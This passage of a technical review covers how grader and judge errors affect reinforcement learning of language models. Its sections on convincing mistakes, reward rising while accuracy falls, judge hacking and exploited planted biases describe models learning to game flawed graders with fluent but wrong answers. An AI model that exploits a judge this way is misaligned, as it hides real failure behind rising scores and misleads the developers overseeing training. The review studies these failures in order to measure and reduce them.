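| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The results fit the claim about the sign of J. They don't show that noisy training reaches the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The gap can also be permanent. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J.

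The two graders with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and false positives did more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies the opposite, since false negatives slow learning more near V = 1. Their main formula fits the result early in training. At V = 0.128, σ is 0.19 for the strict grader and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the model should learn more than twice as fast from the strict grader.

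Models also differ in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This may be because the model had already seen the test questions. Better scores after training are therefore weak evidence that the grader was informative.

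### Errors that affect all answers to a question

Random errors do less harm when they affect a whole group of answers at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and compared several patterns of error at a rate of 10%. The best score on the unit tests was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when they flipped the results for all answers to a problem together, and 0.864 when they flipped each answer's results separately.

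Flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so the model still learns in the right direction on average if p is below 1/2. Flipping each grade independently also distorts the comparison between answers.

This doesn't make shared errors harmless in rollouts. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, whereas a judge that misses a faulty step will probably miss it again. Real errors also depend on the kind of answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), which reported the correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' errors on the same problem, found a correlation close to 0 for answers with units and 0.59 for symbolic expressions.

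Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.487 before training. Each judge was used in a single training run, and the two differed in both the number and the kinds of errors they made.

### A judge that favours one kind of mistake

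*Rate or Fate?* flipped the grade of every wrong answer with the same probability. A judge can have a J well above 0 and still accept one kind of mistake much more often than others.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 55% contain an ordinary mistake and 5% contain one particular convincing mistake. The judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary mistakes and 95% of convincing ones. The fraction of all wrong answers it accepts, f, is then 0.17, and J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus f, is 0.63. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

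| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary mistake | Convincing mistake | W | f | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 76% | 13% | 11% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 83% | 2% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 59% | 0% | 41% | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.15 |

Accuracy doubles in two rounds and then falls to half its starting level. It rises while J is positive and falls once J is negative, so the rule about the sign of J holds throughout. J changes even though the judge does not, because f depends on which mistakes the model makes. Training removes the mistakes that the judge catches and leaves those it misses.

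A developer who watched only the judge's scores would see steady progress, because W rises throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a grader accepts. Checking some answers independently supplies the missing information, and in the paper's experiments this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

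### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly tested how consistent grading errors affect training. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, which let them compare a deliberately faulty grader with an exact one throughout. Random errors delayed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. A grader that consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format.

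Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close to the right number, f rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received a reward, so the rewards provided little signal for improving the model, and its accuracy stalled.

Egashira and colleagues also had the grader accept any answer that contained a particular surface feature. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 64.3% with one feature and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under the exact grader. The more harmful feature appeared alongside a method that produced wrong answers, while the other fitted easily into correct solutions.

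These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature and how much reward it gained by doing so. The initial error rate did not predict them. Accuracy could collapse even when f was very low at the start, and in one comparison a grader with fewer errors caused a collapse while one with more errors caused only a plateau.

Some consistent errors have little effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied existing faults in a set of unit tests. It reported that the faults inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

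*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that models exploited a grader's false positives more when more questions shared them. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so it depends on the model carrying what it learns from one question to another. By the same reasoning, a grader's general preference for a certain style should be riskier than a mistake about a single formula.

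### How a judge's error rates drift

Language-model judges show the same drift. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on mathematics with judges that had no reference answer and did not change during training. Within a model family, weaker judges were sooner to begin accepting more wrong answers. These wrong answers were fluent and confident but contained a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, much like the convincing steps that mislead a judge in rollouts.

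Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for medical answers graded against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

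The true positive rate t can also drift, often upwards. If the model stops using a format the grader rejects, t rises even if the model is no more accurate. Both kinds of drift make an old calibration set unreliable, because it contains the kinds of answers the model wrote before training. MAHALO's judge, for example, overestimated the improvement in a model trained on its verdicts.

### When noise exceeds the differences between answers

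Answers to the same question are often similar in quality, so even a small judging error can reverse their order. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, define a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the variance of true quality within a group of answers divided by the variance of the judge's errors. Take an answer that is one standard deviation better than the average of a group of G answers. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, its advantage has the right sign with probability

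Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For eight answers, this gives:

| SNR | Chance that a better-than-average answer gets a positive advantage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 70% |
| 0.04 | 58% |

Grading the same text repeatedly can underestimate this noise. Zheng and colleagues had three judges score 60 group travel plans and 55 rewordings of each plan that kept its content. For medium and good plans that had to suit eight people, rewording caused 2.6 times as much variance as repeated scoring of identical text. Gemini 3 Flash always gave identical text the same score, but its scores changed when the wording did. Averaging over rollouts would remove only the part of this noise that differs between completions.

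Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can turn small fluctuations into large updates. Two answers that score 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +1 and −1, but so do two answers that score 0.52 and 0.50, where the gap may be only noise.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, leave out the division for this reason. They train a research agent that can use tools for up to 75 turns, and a judge scores each final answer against a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers in the group:

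advantage = own reward − average reward of the others

The scores 0.80 and 0.30 now give +0.50 and −0.50, while a gap of 0.02 gives +0.02 and −0.02.

The change also affects accept-or-reject verdicts. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts four. GRPO therefore reinforces a single false positive especially strongly on a question the model can't solve. The Long-MDR formula gives advantages of 1 and 0.57 in the same two cases, which reduces the ratio between them from 2.65 to 1.75.

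This scaling limits the size of an update, but it can't correct a wrong order, and a large, consistent mistake still has its full effect. Tang and colleagues do not report a comparison with and without the scaling, so its benefit in their system is unmeasured.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and a judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Training on the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the judge GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings.

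Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings helped because they produced fewer ties. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from it. A judge that produces fewer ties can therefore be more useful even if it is slightly less accurate.

Accuracy may still matter. Most of the gains from ratings with GPT-OSS-20B were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-OSS-20B gave a higher score in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, the larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models, and it may favour whatever GPT-OSS-20B rewards. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy against labels set by GPT-OSS-120B and two other models, with no people involved.

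Large differences in judge accuracy can determine whether training helps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. If errors are symmetric, an accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62, so training failed at a J well above the threshold in *Rate or Fate?*.

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to select answers without any training. Having a judge pick the best of several finished answers beat generating a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with forty. Judging unfinished answers was less reliable. When a search kept the highest-scoring partial answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 40.5 and 54.8 on science questions, compared with 55.1 when it wrote a single answer. The search helped in most other cases. These results give some support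 to grading completed rollouts instead of prefixes, although the two methods differed in more than whether the judged answers were finished.

The finding about ties suggests labelling steps with the fractional label, or an average of ratings, instead of the any-success label when a search has to choose between similar steps. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not train a PRM.

### Random errors in step labels

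In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested noisy step labels directly. They compared PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs), which score whole solutions and learn only from whether the final answer is right. They trained two versions of each, one that outputs a score immediately and one that first writes an explanation.

The noise experiment randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. The PRM that immediately gives a score became much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while the PRM that writes explanations held up better.

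The explanations in the training data may be part of the reason. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote them, and Lee and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched the step labels. If this filter was applied after the flips, it would discard many bad labels, because a competent explanation seldom agrees with a random error. But it would keep a judge's mistake whenever QwQ-32B made the same one.

Results on other subjects are consistent with harm from noisy labels but don't isolate it. In mathematics, with human labels, the PRM that scores immediately beat the matching ORM. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two did about equally well, and the ORM that writes explanations did best overall. Llama-3.1-70B had labelled the steps for these subjects by reading them, without rollouts. Lee and colleagues blame errors in its labels and the length of the solutions, but the subject, the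 labeller and the length all differed from the mathematics experiment.

### Errors that grow with solution length

Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on length. For example, when a developer multiplies step scores, the errors in their logarithms add up.

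Taking the lowest step score doesn't avoid the problem, since one mistaken low score is enough to reject a good solution. If a PRM wrongly and independently rejects 3% of sound steps, it passes 74% of sound solutions with ten steps but only 30% of those with forty.

The experiments support this more clearly for the PRM that writes explanations than for the one that scores immediately. Lee and colleagues compared each PRM's improvement over choosing the most common answer with the average solution length in each subject, and found a correlation of −0.61 for the first and −0.06 for the second. The stronger correlation may also reflect the filter, which removed many long solutions because their explanations had to match the label at every step. Keeping only the solutions on which rollouts and a direct judge agree could also remove many long ones.

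### What this implies for judge-graded rollouts

No published study appears to have added a judge's errors to rollout step labels and then trained a PRM on them. The nearest work, including a study by Ding and colleagues, examines errors caused by the completer when the final answers are known. Lee and colleagues added errors to step labels, but at random, whereas a judge's errors depend on the text. Egashira and colleagues used errors that depend on the text, but they rewarded whole answers rather than individual steps.

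The judge's errors should do less harm in labelling than in reinforcement learning, because the completer does not learn from the judge's verdicts and so doesn't shift towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In the example with the convincing mistake, the labels would come from the starting mix, where J is 0.63, and the mistake would not become more common during labelling. A PRM trained on those labels would still learn the judge's preference for the mistake.

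A developer who uses the PRM to choose between solutions may end up selecting for its errors. Suppose the PRM gives its highest score to solutions with the convincing mistake, which make up 5% of the candidates. It would select such a solution 34% of the time from eight candidates and 96% of the time from sixty-four. The solutions chosen by the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested did not get worse as the number of candidates rose to forty, at least according to GPT-OSS-120B.

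Using the PRM's scores as a training reward can teach the model to make the favoured mistake more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when it was trained on a PRM's scores. In another case, 43% of a model's gain in PRM reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers.
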